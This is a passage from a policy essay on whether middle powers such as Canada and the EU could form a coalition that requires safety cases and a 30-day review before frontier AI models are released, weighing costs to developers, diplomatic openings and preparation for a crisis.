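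Both aims can conflict with an approval rule. A country that has just bargained for early access will be reluctant to keep the model from its own companies for a month. Caffarra (2026) argues in *“Middle Power Leverage” is Vassalage with Better Branding* that a related plan by Leicht, to tie European industry to American laboratories, would leave Europe even more captive. If so, a European threat to refuse American models would also be harder to believe.

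A coalition would be most likely to succeed if it asked for little. It could request the test results that a developer already gives American officials, a written safety case, and 30 days to review them. OpenAI accepted a 13-day delay for the US government, and several bills in Congress would require more. The developer would lose about $0.5 billion if it launched elsewhere first, or $2 billion if it delayed the launch everywhere. The US government might tolerate this from allies, especially if they shared their findings.

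Even a modest request needs a government to organise it. At a meeting in Ottawa in June, one adviser wanted a coalition because "nothing would happen" if Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, called for a pause in AI development, according to BetaKit's *AI experts want a middle-power coalition to set safety guardrails*. Earlier that year, Carney had called on middle powers to work together, but in the week of the meeting he reportedly agreed that the United States could lead a coalition on AI risks.

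On 30 October, Canada and the European Union launched an alliance on supply chains, economic security and foreign policy (*Joint Statement*, 2026), which could give an approval coalition a diplomatic starting point. In *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions*, Liu (2026) favours small groups of countries with complementary strengths. Two or three governments could begin by accepting each other's reviews and let others join later.

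Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock* (2026) describes global coordination as nearly impossible for now and advises governments to prepare for a crisis that might change this. If an AI system caused a disaster, the United States might drop its objections to foreign reviews or want help with its own reviews. Countries that had already agreed on a format for safety cases and trained people to assess them could provide that help within weeks.
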